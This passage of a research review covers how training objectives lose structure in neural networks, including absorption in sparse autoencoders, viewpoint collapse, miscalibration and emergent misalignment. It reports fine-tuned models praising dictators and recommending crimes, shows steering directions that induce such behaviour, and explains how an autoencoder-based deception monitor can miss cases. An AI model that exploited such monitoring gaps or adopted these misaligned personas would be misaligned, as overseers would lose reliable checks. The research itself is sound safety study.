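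The Picbreeder networks are tiny, and each learns a single picture. Training on one skull does not reward a network for using the same mechanism on both sides. A network trained on thousands of different skulls might learn to share a mechanism, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. The result also depends on the architecture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions to Picbreeder images within a narrow range of depths and connection densities.

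The bred networks are an unusual standard of comparison because they were selected for the very property that a weight sweep tests. Offspring differ from their parents partly through random changes to weights, and people kept the ones they found interesting. Over many generations, this favoured networks whose weights change the picture in meaningful ways. The bred skull proves that such a network can exist, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training would find one. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar et al., 2026) recreates Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the parents, which could provide more networks for comparison.

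Kumar, Clune and colleagues judged the hidden units and the sweeps by eye. They chose representative sweeps that showed each network at its best, and published the full set. They also checked whether the trained network was orderly in some other combination of its units. Recombining the units along their main directions of variation made the images only slightly tidier, and changing weights in random directions still distorted the skull. Networks built from standard units had similarly disorganised activity. Lehman and Stanley's forgetting test is stronger evidence because it produces a number, but both researchers also worked on the original study and the penalty.

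Evidence from large language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that it has separate mechanisms for adding different things, although a single unreliable mechanism could also make such mistakes. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues point out that it might have unified its arithmetic or just learned enough separate rules to cover more cases. Since a model with fractured representations could answer rightly or wrongly, its answers alone cannot show whether it has them.

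Studies of models' internal workings give more direct support. Kumar, Clune and colleagues cite an analysis of an Othello model, which found that it used many rules for specific squares instead of a general rule for updating the board. They also cite work showing that language models do arithmetic with many rules that each apply only in a limited range.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Each symbol combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data marked them as separate. Tracking every combination of their states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The transformers' activity settled into about 10 dimensions, with a separate set of directions for each process.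 This happened under ordinary next-symbol training without weight decay. The experiment shows that training can keep independent factors apart, but it doesn't test whether a network uses one mechanism wherever the same job recurs.

Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for large models is mixed. Researchers have found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and days of the week, yet GPT-5's score on following instructions fell by 18.3% when prompts were changed without affecting their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that language models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of topics with little, but they have not tested this.

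## Sparse autoencoders and the features they absorb

Researchers often use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to look for orderly structure inside a language model. It describes the model's activity using only a few of its many thousands of units at once, and researchers hope that each unit will match a concept people can recognise. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active units, so it can produce units that seem to match a concept but miss some instances of it.

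### How a sparse autoencoder works

Language models seem to represent many concepts as directions in their activity. A layer can represent more concepts than it has numbers if the directions overlap slightly, but each number then responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. From a layer's activity x, it computes

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

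where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, z lists the activations of the units, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of W₁ determines when a unit is active, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction. The usual loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z).

A sparsity penalty keeps most of the autoencoder's units at zero. Some designs instead limit the number of active units, for example to an average of 40 per token (a word or part of a word). Autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, often have 65,536 units, about 28 for each number in the layer's activation vector. The crosscoders used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning are a variant of sparse autoencoders.

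Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that nobody knows a model's true features in advance, so the loss used to train a sparse autoencoder is only a proxy for finding meaningful ones. Sparsity is part of this proxy objective, and the fidelity objective is to find units that match real concepts.

### Why the penalty rewards a unit that fails

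The word "short" starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "short" as a direction h, both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring any other features, "sand" produces s and "short" produces s + h. The most readable autoencoder would have one unit for each direction, and both units would be active on "short".

Another solution activates fewer units on "short". The S unit can respond to s − h instead of s, so that its input on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0 and it does not activate. The "short" unit then adds s + h to the reconstruction instead of just h. Both solutions reconstruct both words perfectly.

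| Solution | Active on "sand" | Active on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units | S unit | S unit and "short" unit |
| Absorption | S unit | "short" unit |

If "short" makes up a fraction p of inputs and other S words make up a fraction q, the average number of active units is q + 2p with separate units and q + p with absorption, a reduction of p. For example, if p is 0.05 and q is 0.20, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

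Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and proved that training can reach it gradually. Let the S unit respond to s − δh and the "short" unit add h + δs, with δ between 0 and 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average sum of activations is

q + p(2 − δ).

Every small increase in δ therefore lowers the loss. In the proof, the "short" unit's direction can grow longer as it takes on more of s. Many autoencoders fix this length at 1, so the unit's activation must rise to √2 instead. The summed activations then fall by about 0.59p, which still favours absorption.

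The autoencoder's reconstruction still contains s, so it preserves the information that "short" starts with S, but a person who looks only at the S unit can't see it. The loss doesn't measure the unit's reliability, so training reduces that reliability to gain sparsity, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine reduces attributes that its proxy omits.

In simulations with four known features, Chanin and colleagues' autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature implied another, the specific feature absorbed the more general one. Absorption was only partial in two cases. When the general feature varied in strength, its unit's activation fell from 1 to about 0.2, and when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, it fell to about 0.7. Absorption also occurred in a design that fixed the number of active units, because a unit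 not needed for one feature can reduce the error on another.

### Absorption in real language models

One public autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B has a unit that looks like a detector for words starting with S. Chanin and colleagues found that it does not activate on "short", but a unit for that particular word does. The "short" unit's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of the S unit's. But its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount along the S direction.

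Switching off the "short" unit made the model much less confident that the word starts with S. After the researchers removed the S direction from that unit, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been using the direction that the unit had absorbed.

To measure absorption more widely, they used the following procedure.

1. Train a linear probe on the layer's activity to recognise each first letter.
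2. Find the main units for the letter, adding units as long as each one clearly improves detection.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main units are silent.
4. Estimate how much each active unit contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter.
5. Count the word as absorbed if one unit contributes far more than any other and its direction is slightly similar to the probe's.

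The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words starting with the letter that the probe recognises.

The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, none of which matched the probe at recognising first letters. Absorption was more common in autoencoders with more units and in those with fewer units active at a time. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several units. It also fails after layer 17, since by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later position in the text.

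A later benchmark, SAEBench, measures how much each unit contributes to the probe's direction instead of switching units off. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) note in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* that this gives more consistent results across layers. Absorption rates from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss so that smaller parts of the autoencoder must also reconstruct the activity on their own. In the version with 65,536 units, the first 2,048 must do this, as must the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. If the S unit is in the smallest group and the "short" unit is not, that group's reconstruction error increases when the S unit does not fire on "short".

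With an average of 40 active units per token, absorption was 0.49 in a standard autoencoder and 0.05 in the nested one. The nested autoencoder explained slightly less of the variance (70%, compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a separate problem with the smaller groups. If an autoencoder has room for an S unit but not a "short" unit, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of h into the S unit. In a simulation with the same frequencies as the example above, the unit's direction contained about a quarter as much h as s. This mixing, called hedging, gets worse as the autoencoder gets smaller, whereas absorption gets worse as it gets larger. Nested autoencoders therefore have less absorption but more hedging. Weighting the sizes differently in the loss improves the balance but doesn't eliminate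 either problem.

### Consistency across inputs

The ordinary penalty is computed on one input at a time, so it does not reward an autoencoder for using the same unit to represent a concept across inputs. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty computed over a whole batch. For each unit, the method takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations across the batch. It then adds the results for pairs of units with similar directions.

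Suppose a batch contains 100 S words, 20 of which are "short", and every unit's direction has length 1.

| Solution | S unit | "Short" unit | Ordinary penalty | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 1 on 100 words | 1 on 20 words | 120 | 14.5 |
| Absorption | 1 on 80 words | 1.41 on 20 words | 108.3 | 15.3 |

Compared with separate units, absorption lowers the ordinary penalty but raises the batch penalty. The method also multiplies the batch penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions. This factor is zero for the separate units and 0.5 for the absorbing pair, so unrelated concepts do not incur the penalty. Jin and colleagues proved that the batch penalty discourages absorption under a condition that 88.1% of the absorbing pairs in their trained autoencoders met.

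They compared their method with standard and nested autoencoders and with one that penalises similar directions. All averaged 100 active units per token. In the last column, 1 means that replacing the layer's activity with the reconstruction leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, and 0 means that it does as much harm as deleting the activity.

| Autoencoder | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B | Absorption, Qwen3-8B | Output preserved, Gemma-2-2B |
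|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.962 |
| Nested | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.960 |
| Dissimilar directions | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 | 0.962 |
| Batch penalty | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.963 |

The batch penalty reduced absorption by about two thirds on Gemma without worsening reconstruction. The nested autoencoder still had the least absorption on Gemma and Llama, and its reconstruction was only slightly worse. On Qwen, even the standard autoencoder had little absorption, so the rate depends heavily on the model and perhaps the layer.

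Nested autoencoders can also learn different units each time they train. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) repeatedly trained one, kept the units that mattered most for predicting the next token, froze what those units respond to, and restarted training. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 reusable units. New autoencoders built around this core had less absorption than ordinary nested ones, but their units were much harder to interpret when very few could be active.

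### When a split is the right description

A large autoencoder may split a general unit into several specific ones, such as units for algebra and geometry instead of one for mathematics, which is called feature splitting. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found separate units for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. They do not consider such splits necessarily harmful, because the units are easy to identify and together still cover the concept.

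A split may even be the best sparse description. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare the cost of one general unit, such as fruit, with that of separate units for apple, banana and pear. Each specific direction is v + αr, where v is the shared fruit direction, r is particular to that fruit, and α sets the size of the difference. If k fruits are present and each active unit costs λ, separate units cost λk and leave no error. A single fruit unit costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it is at least as cheap only if

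λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

With α² at 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two fruits and 0.67 for four. If only one fruit is present, the specific unit always wins, because it also costs λ and leaves no error. (Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the opposite case, in which a general unit replaces the specific ones.)

The sparsest description may leave out a concept that the model uses. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder with units for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. If the model treats all punctuation alike in some computation, the units do not show this directly. However, Makelov and colleagues warn that a test based on concepts people have chosen may undervalue an autoencoder that organises the same information differently. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers still don't know whether a single correct set of units exists.

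Absorption is harder to defend than splitting. The S unit in Gemma is active on most words that start with S, so anyone inspecting it would reasonably but wrongly conclude that it detects them all.

### Relying on an autoencoder to check a model

Suppose a safety team monitors a model with a unit that seems to detect deception. The team reads a sample of texts that activate the unit and finds that all of them are deceptive. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but the team can't tell from this sample what deception the unit misses. If another unit represents forged invoices, the deception unit may not activate on them.

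The team would also struggle to measure such gaps. Researchers can check first-letter features against the spelling of each word, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can deceive. Automatic interpretability scores may not help either. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the standard and nested autoencoders both scored 0.931, although one had about five times as much absorption as the other. To produce that score, one language model describes when a unit is active and another uses the description to predict the unit's activity on 15 new texts, so a few missing cases hardly affect the result.

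Current designs have greatly reduced absorption on the first-letter test, but this does not show that their units match a model's real concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

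A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data more accurately without learning the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that one design did this on artificial data by exploiting the overlap between features.

If the team has labelled examples of deception, a linear probe is often at least as good a detector as a sparse autoencoder. Martin-Linares and Ling think the main advantage of autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody has labelled. An active unit can help identify such a concept, but an inactive one is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because another unit may have absorbed it or the autoencoder may have no unit for it. Makelov and colleagues found that when two concepts mattered for a task, autoencoders tended to learn only the one with the stronger signal, even if the difference was small.

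## Language models trained towards one viewpoint or one narrow behaviour

A view that never appears in a model's answers may still be present in the model, just as a concept may be present when its unit in a sparse autoencoder does not activate. Post-training changes how likely different responses are, so if a view disappears afterwards, the information behind it may be deleted or just unused. The proxy objective is the reward or the set of example answers. The fidelity objective is that the model can still argue another side when a user asks, estimate how likely its answers are to be right, and behave as before on topics that the training did not cover.

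### How a small preference becomes near-certainty

Reinforcement learning from human ratings usually maximises

average reward − (1/b) × KL divergence from the original model.

A larger b makes the KL penalty weaker. For any one prompt, the best possible solution gives each response y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(b r(y)) / Z,

where p₀(y) is the original probability, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this formula for one response by the same formula for another removes Z:

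p(y₁) / p(y₂) = [p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂)] × exp(b [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]).

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) apply this to opposing views in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. If every response expressing one view earns D more reward than every response expressing the other, training multiplies the odds of the favoured view by exp(bD). The results below assume even odds at the start and a D of 0.2.

| b | Odds multiplied by | Share of the favoured view |
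|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 20 | 54.6 | 98% |
| 50 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Even when the reward is perfectly accurate, a slight but genuine preference for one view is enough to push the other almost entirely out of the model's answers. This differs from overoptimisation, where a rising proxy score eventually lowers the true one. Supervised fine-tuning on a single example answer goes further, because its loss is lowest when that answer has a probability of 1.

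### Training towards one end of a value

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether training a model towards one viewpoint changes only its default answers or also its ability to take the other side on request. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. For example, one question offers a fixed travel plan or a loose one, and the choice reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. The researchers trained twelve copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one for each end of each dimension. They kept back every question about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics, for testing.

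They measured the model's default, which is the action it prefers when the prompt mentions no viewpoint, and the shares of questions that were steerable and recognised. A question counts as steerable if the model picks the matching action whichever of the two viewpoints the prompt tells it to follow. It counts as recognised if the model identifies which action expresses each viewpoint. Random guessing scores about 25% on these last two measures, and always picking the same action scores zero.

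| Llama-3.1 | Trained side is the default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The other two models showed a similar pattern. The results were almost the same for work and family, which the training had left out. Steerability also fell in Llama-3.1 under reinforcement learning and in GPT-4.1 mini under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In both cases, it fell faster when b was larger.

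Disagreement among raters did little to keep the trained side from becoming the default. With reinforcement learning at b = 1,000, the trained side became the default on 92% of questions when the preference data were unanimous, 93% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the preferences, and 70% when they reversed 45%. With 45% reversed, the reward models favoured the trained side on only about two thirds of questions, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified whatever small preference the reward model had on each question, in either direction.

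### What the models could still do

When steering failed, recognition had usually failed too. On a smaller set of questions, the models recognised the requested answer but did not choose it, which looks more like refusal. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned Llama models only on recognition questions, without instructions to follow a viewpoint. Steering and recognition both soon rose above 90%, and the models mostly still defaulted to the side they were originally fine-tuned on.

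Before this repair, the models could still express the opposing view, so training probably hadn't deleted it. When they were asked to express that view in their own words, an AI judge gave their answers an average of 5.1, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested view. The original model scored 6.3. But the trained models almost never chose the opposing action from a list.

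The recognition score of 11% also suggests that the model had information about the opposing view but mostly did not use it. A model with no information about the two viewpoints could have scored about 25% by guessing. To score lower, the trained model must often have picked the same action whichever viewpoint the question described. The recognition questions look much like the training questions, so the habit of giving the trained answer may have overridden this task too. Some of the information may also have become harder to extract, but Dierking and colleagues examined only the models' outputs, not their internal activity.

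They caution that the repair does not prove that the loss of recognition causes the loss of steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so training on one may have transferred to the other. Their results on US political surveys support this caution. When they trained a model towards the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

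The effect of the KL penalty is also less clear than the multiple-choice results suggest. After reinforcement learning, models trained with a strong penalty were less steerable in their written answers than models trained with a weak one.

### Setting a target for each view

A narrow default may be exactly what a developer wants. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products by default but should switch when it learns that the user is vegan. For prompts where the default itself should vary, they propose another objective. The developer chooses a distribution q, which sets how often each view should appear, and training subtracts a second penalty:

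(1/h) × KL divergence of the model's mix of views from q.

A smaller h makes this penalty stronger. In the best solution, the share of each view is proportional to

(share under ordinary reward training)^(1−a) × (share in q)^a, where a = b / (b + h).

In the earlier example with b at 20, ordinary training gives the favoured view a 98% share. If q is an even split and h is 5, then a is 0.8 and that share falls to 69%. Weakening the first penalty without limit raises that share only to 73%. Within each view, responses keep the same relative probabilities that ordinary reward training would give them, so the model can still learn to express both views well.

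An AI judge rates the view in each sampled answer. In two preliminary tests, training moved a model's answers closer to the target on one cultural dimension and increased its reward on another. The researchers have not yet tested whether this training also preserves steerability.

### Less varied answers

Narrowing is harder to interpret in released models because their post-training combines many goals. Some of it is an improvement, since a model's answers also become less varied when it stops giving wrong ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate training stages. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from 7-billion-parameter versions and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage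 of the original model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and its supervised examples came from only two other models. Instruct answers directly and learned from a wider range of sources. Both models went through the same sequence of training methods but lost diversity at different stages, so the method alone does not explain the loss. Instruct's training started from the supervised version of Think and regained a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost, so further training can reverse some of the damage. Switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore its diversity. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but solved only 50 to 61%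 of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only, to separate a real loss of variety from the removal of errors. The share of the diversity loss that remained was 83% on an instruction-following test, 57 to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another.

The lost variety matters when people sample several answers and take the most common one. On algebra problems, Think without its written reasoning and a version of RL-Zero trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero version's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

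Contested questions have no correct answers to filter by. Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a dataset that includes value-laden topics, but this measure does not show which viewpoints disappeared. Post-trained models wrote better stories than the original model in over 97% of comparisons, but their stories were much more alike. Whether that counts as damage depends on whether a user wants one good story or several different ones.

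Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied on questions it has never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tracked two models during training on mathematics and compared their answers with the same number of answers sampled from the original models. The models being trained solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer than the originals. They also produced fewer distinct answers to the questions that remained unsolved. Since every answer to those questions received the same reward of zero, the rewards did not favour one answer over another, and the narrowing must have spread from other questions.

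Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, offers an explanation based on the models' representations. The output head scores each next token by multiplying the token's weights by the features of the input. When training rewards a token, part of the update adds a multiple of the current input's features to that token's weights. This also raises the token's score on other inputs, in proportion to how similar their features are to those of the current input.

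In two models with about 3 billion parameters, features from different inputs had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. If all feature vectors had the same length, rewarding a token on one input would boost it more than 60% as much on a typical other input. The model tends to sample tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so rewarding them raises its confidence across inputs. This mechanism is only part of the explanation, because updates to the earlier layers can distinguish between inputs better.

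Song and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding rare answers. If the model has already given an answer to a question N times, the bonus is 1/√N. This bonus helped during training but did not reliably improve results on new questions. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for answers it has given more than four times.

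### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is right 70% of the time but always 95% confident has an error of 25 percentage points. Developers may deliberately narrow a model's default behaviour, but they have no reason to want overconfidence.

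*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions before and after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1. Adding the usual chat format brought the total increase in error to 15.8 points. Error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but from 6.2 to 42.1 in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

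The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. Attributing the same answer to the user reduced calibration error by an average of 10, 18 or 26 points, depending on how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for the model's confidence. But average confidence also fell, by 16, 18 and 27 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from overconfident models becoming less confident in all their answers, which does not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

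Further training can repair calibration, at least on the tasks it covers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with a Qwen model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, partly on the model's own correct answers, reduced its calibration error to 3.4 points, while more reinforcement learning left it at 13.5. The training data covered all seven benchmark tasks, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

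*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) links supervised training to worse calibration and suggests that less diverse features may be a cause. Label smoothing reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy.

This damage is easy to miss because developers rarely report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

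### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

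The leading explanations assume that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects a helpful assistant from among them. Harmful fine-tuning might bring out a different character that the model can already represent. It might also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) presents evidence of such damage. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model then played 100 characters and rated 30 statements or questions about morality from 0 to 5, ten times per character. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's ratings were at one end of the scale. The figure was 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

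The consistency of repeated answers, measured as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated ratings, also fell. It dropped by 75% after training on insecure code (roughly 4 times the spread) and by 60% after training on secure code (roughly 2.5 times). MMLU scores showed no statistically detectable fall, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the change.

Costa and Vicente also recorded the activity of Qwen3-235B as it took on 1,000 characters. They calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the activity varies along:

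(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one main direction. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.7. Shifting all the characters by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged, so a fall cannot come from a uniform move towards a harmful character. In the last layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after insecure code, about 7 points more than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point.

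The secure-code control shows that ordinary fine-tuning causes much of this damage. The internal evidence also comes from a model, Qwen3, that fine-tuning had harmed in other ways. An AI judge scored the coherence of its open-ended answers at 99 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 51 after training on insecure code and 46 after training on secure code.

### Removing and adding a harmful character

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the recruitment explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The method works as follows.

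1. Before any harmful fine-tuning, give the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as cautious.
2. Subtract the internal activity in one case from the activity in the other. The answer is identical, so the difference reflects the description of the speaker.
3. Repeat this in four unrelated subject areas and find a small set of directions that captures the differences.
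4. Fine-tune the model on harmful data while removing all activity along those directions.

The directions from the four areas overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding activity along the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

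Nadaf tested only one model, and the results have other limits. Removing the directions prevented the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour as well as preventing its spread. The random directions may have carried much less of the model's activity, which would make them a weak control. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the behaviour may not depend on those directions alone once it has formed.

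Evidence from four other models supports recruitment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on harmless advice. Training on harmful advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant.

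Vetter and colleagues made 62% of a well-behaved Gemma model's answers misaligned by amplifying one feature, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they selected could induce misalignment, but randomly chosen ones almost never did. In misaligned models, adjusting a single feature could reduce the share of misaligned answers to about 1%, which suggests that the fine-tuned models could still behave like the ordinary assistant.

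### Training a model against what it represents as true

Misalignment can also follow from data with no harmful content. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong, and the models lost little general ability. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answer a higher probability.

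The researchers then trained models on one false fact at a time and used a linear probe to estimate how strongly each model still represented the true version. Models that represented the true version more strongly became more misaligned. Across 12 facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, although a fact about Pluto produced more misalignment than expected from this pattern.

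They also taught each false fact with two datasets, one generated from a prompt that told the model to assert the fact and the other from a prompt that described a coherent world in which it was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that models become misaligned when training makes them assert things that they do not represent as true. The evidence is mainly correlational, though, and the strength of the true fact is not the only influence, since the coherent-world dataset produced less misalignment even when that strength was equal.

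Recruitment fits the single-fact results better than a general blurring of the model's distinctions. Misalignment was greatest where the true version remained strongest, whereas if blurring were the main cause, it should have been greatest where the true and false versions had become hardest to tell apart. A model that still represents the truth but asserts something else resembles a dishonest speaker, and in the experiments with wrong answers, the models' activity also shifted along directions associated with dishonesty. The experiments with five levels of wrongness are less clear, because a truthfulness probe separated true answers from false ones less well as misalignment rose.

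This evidence, together with the interventions on character directions, makes recruitment the better explanation of the misalignment. The loss of distinct characters looks like additional damage, much of which also occurs after harmless fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente accept that both can happen in the same model, and they propose an experiment that could separate them. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while adding a term to the training loss that preserves the answers it originally gave in character. If the model still became misaligned while its characters stayed distinct, that would show that losing their distinctness is not necessary for the misalignment.

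## How lost structure is detected, and what each test misses

No single test can detect every kind of damage to a representation. A probe can find information that the model ignores, and two representations can score as almost identical even though one has lost a feature.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of the activity predicts a property | Information in another format, and whether the model uses what the probe finds |
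| Similarity score | The overall arrangement of inputs has changed | The loss of a feature that varies little |
| Fitted comparison with people or brains | No weighting of the model's features reproduces the data | Differences in how strongly the model represents each feature |
| Removing or swapping a feature | The output depends on the feature | Features that nobody has located |
| Stitching | Another network can use the representation for its own task | Anything that task does not need |
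| Held-out tasks | The representation supports those tasks | Everything the tasks leave out |

### Probes

If a linear probe succeeds on new inputs, some weighted sum of the layer's activity predicts the property, but the model may never compute that sum. Probes recovered the true number of legs on the edited ostriches from models that still gave the usual number.

A probe for one property can also succeed by using another that is correlated with it. In the two-feature example, where a and b have a correlation of 0.9, a linear probe on a code that keeps only a explains 81% of the variance in b. Only a test on data where a and b vary independently would show that the code contains nothing else about b.

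A powerful enough probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. Even a linear probe with 2,048 features and a constant term can almost always fit any assignment of two labels to 2,049 images, including a random one, so its accuracy on its training data means very little. Testing on new images solves this problem, but text is harder because new sentences consist mostly of words the probe has already seen.

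One control for text is to give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same probe to predict these labels. If the probe is 97% accurate on parts of speech and 90% accurate on the random labels, it could be doing well mainly by memorising words. That explanation is much less likely if it is only 30% accurate on the random labels. Another control is to train the probe on an untrained copy of the network, since random weights can preserve a lot of information about the input.

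A failed probe is harder to interpret. Kleinman and colleagues prove that the usable information a decoder extracts can't exceed the mutual information. The shortfall is

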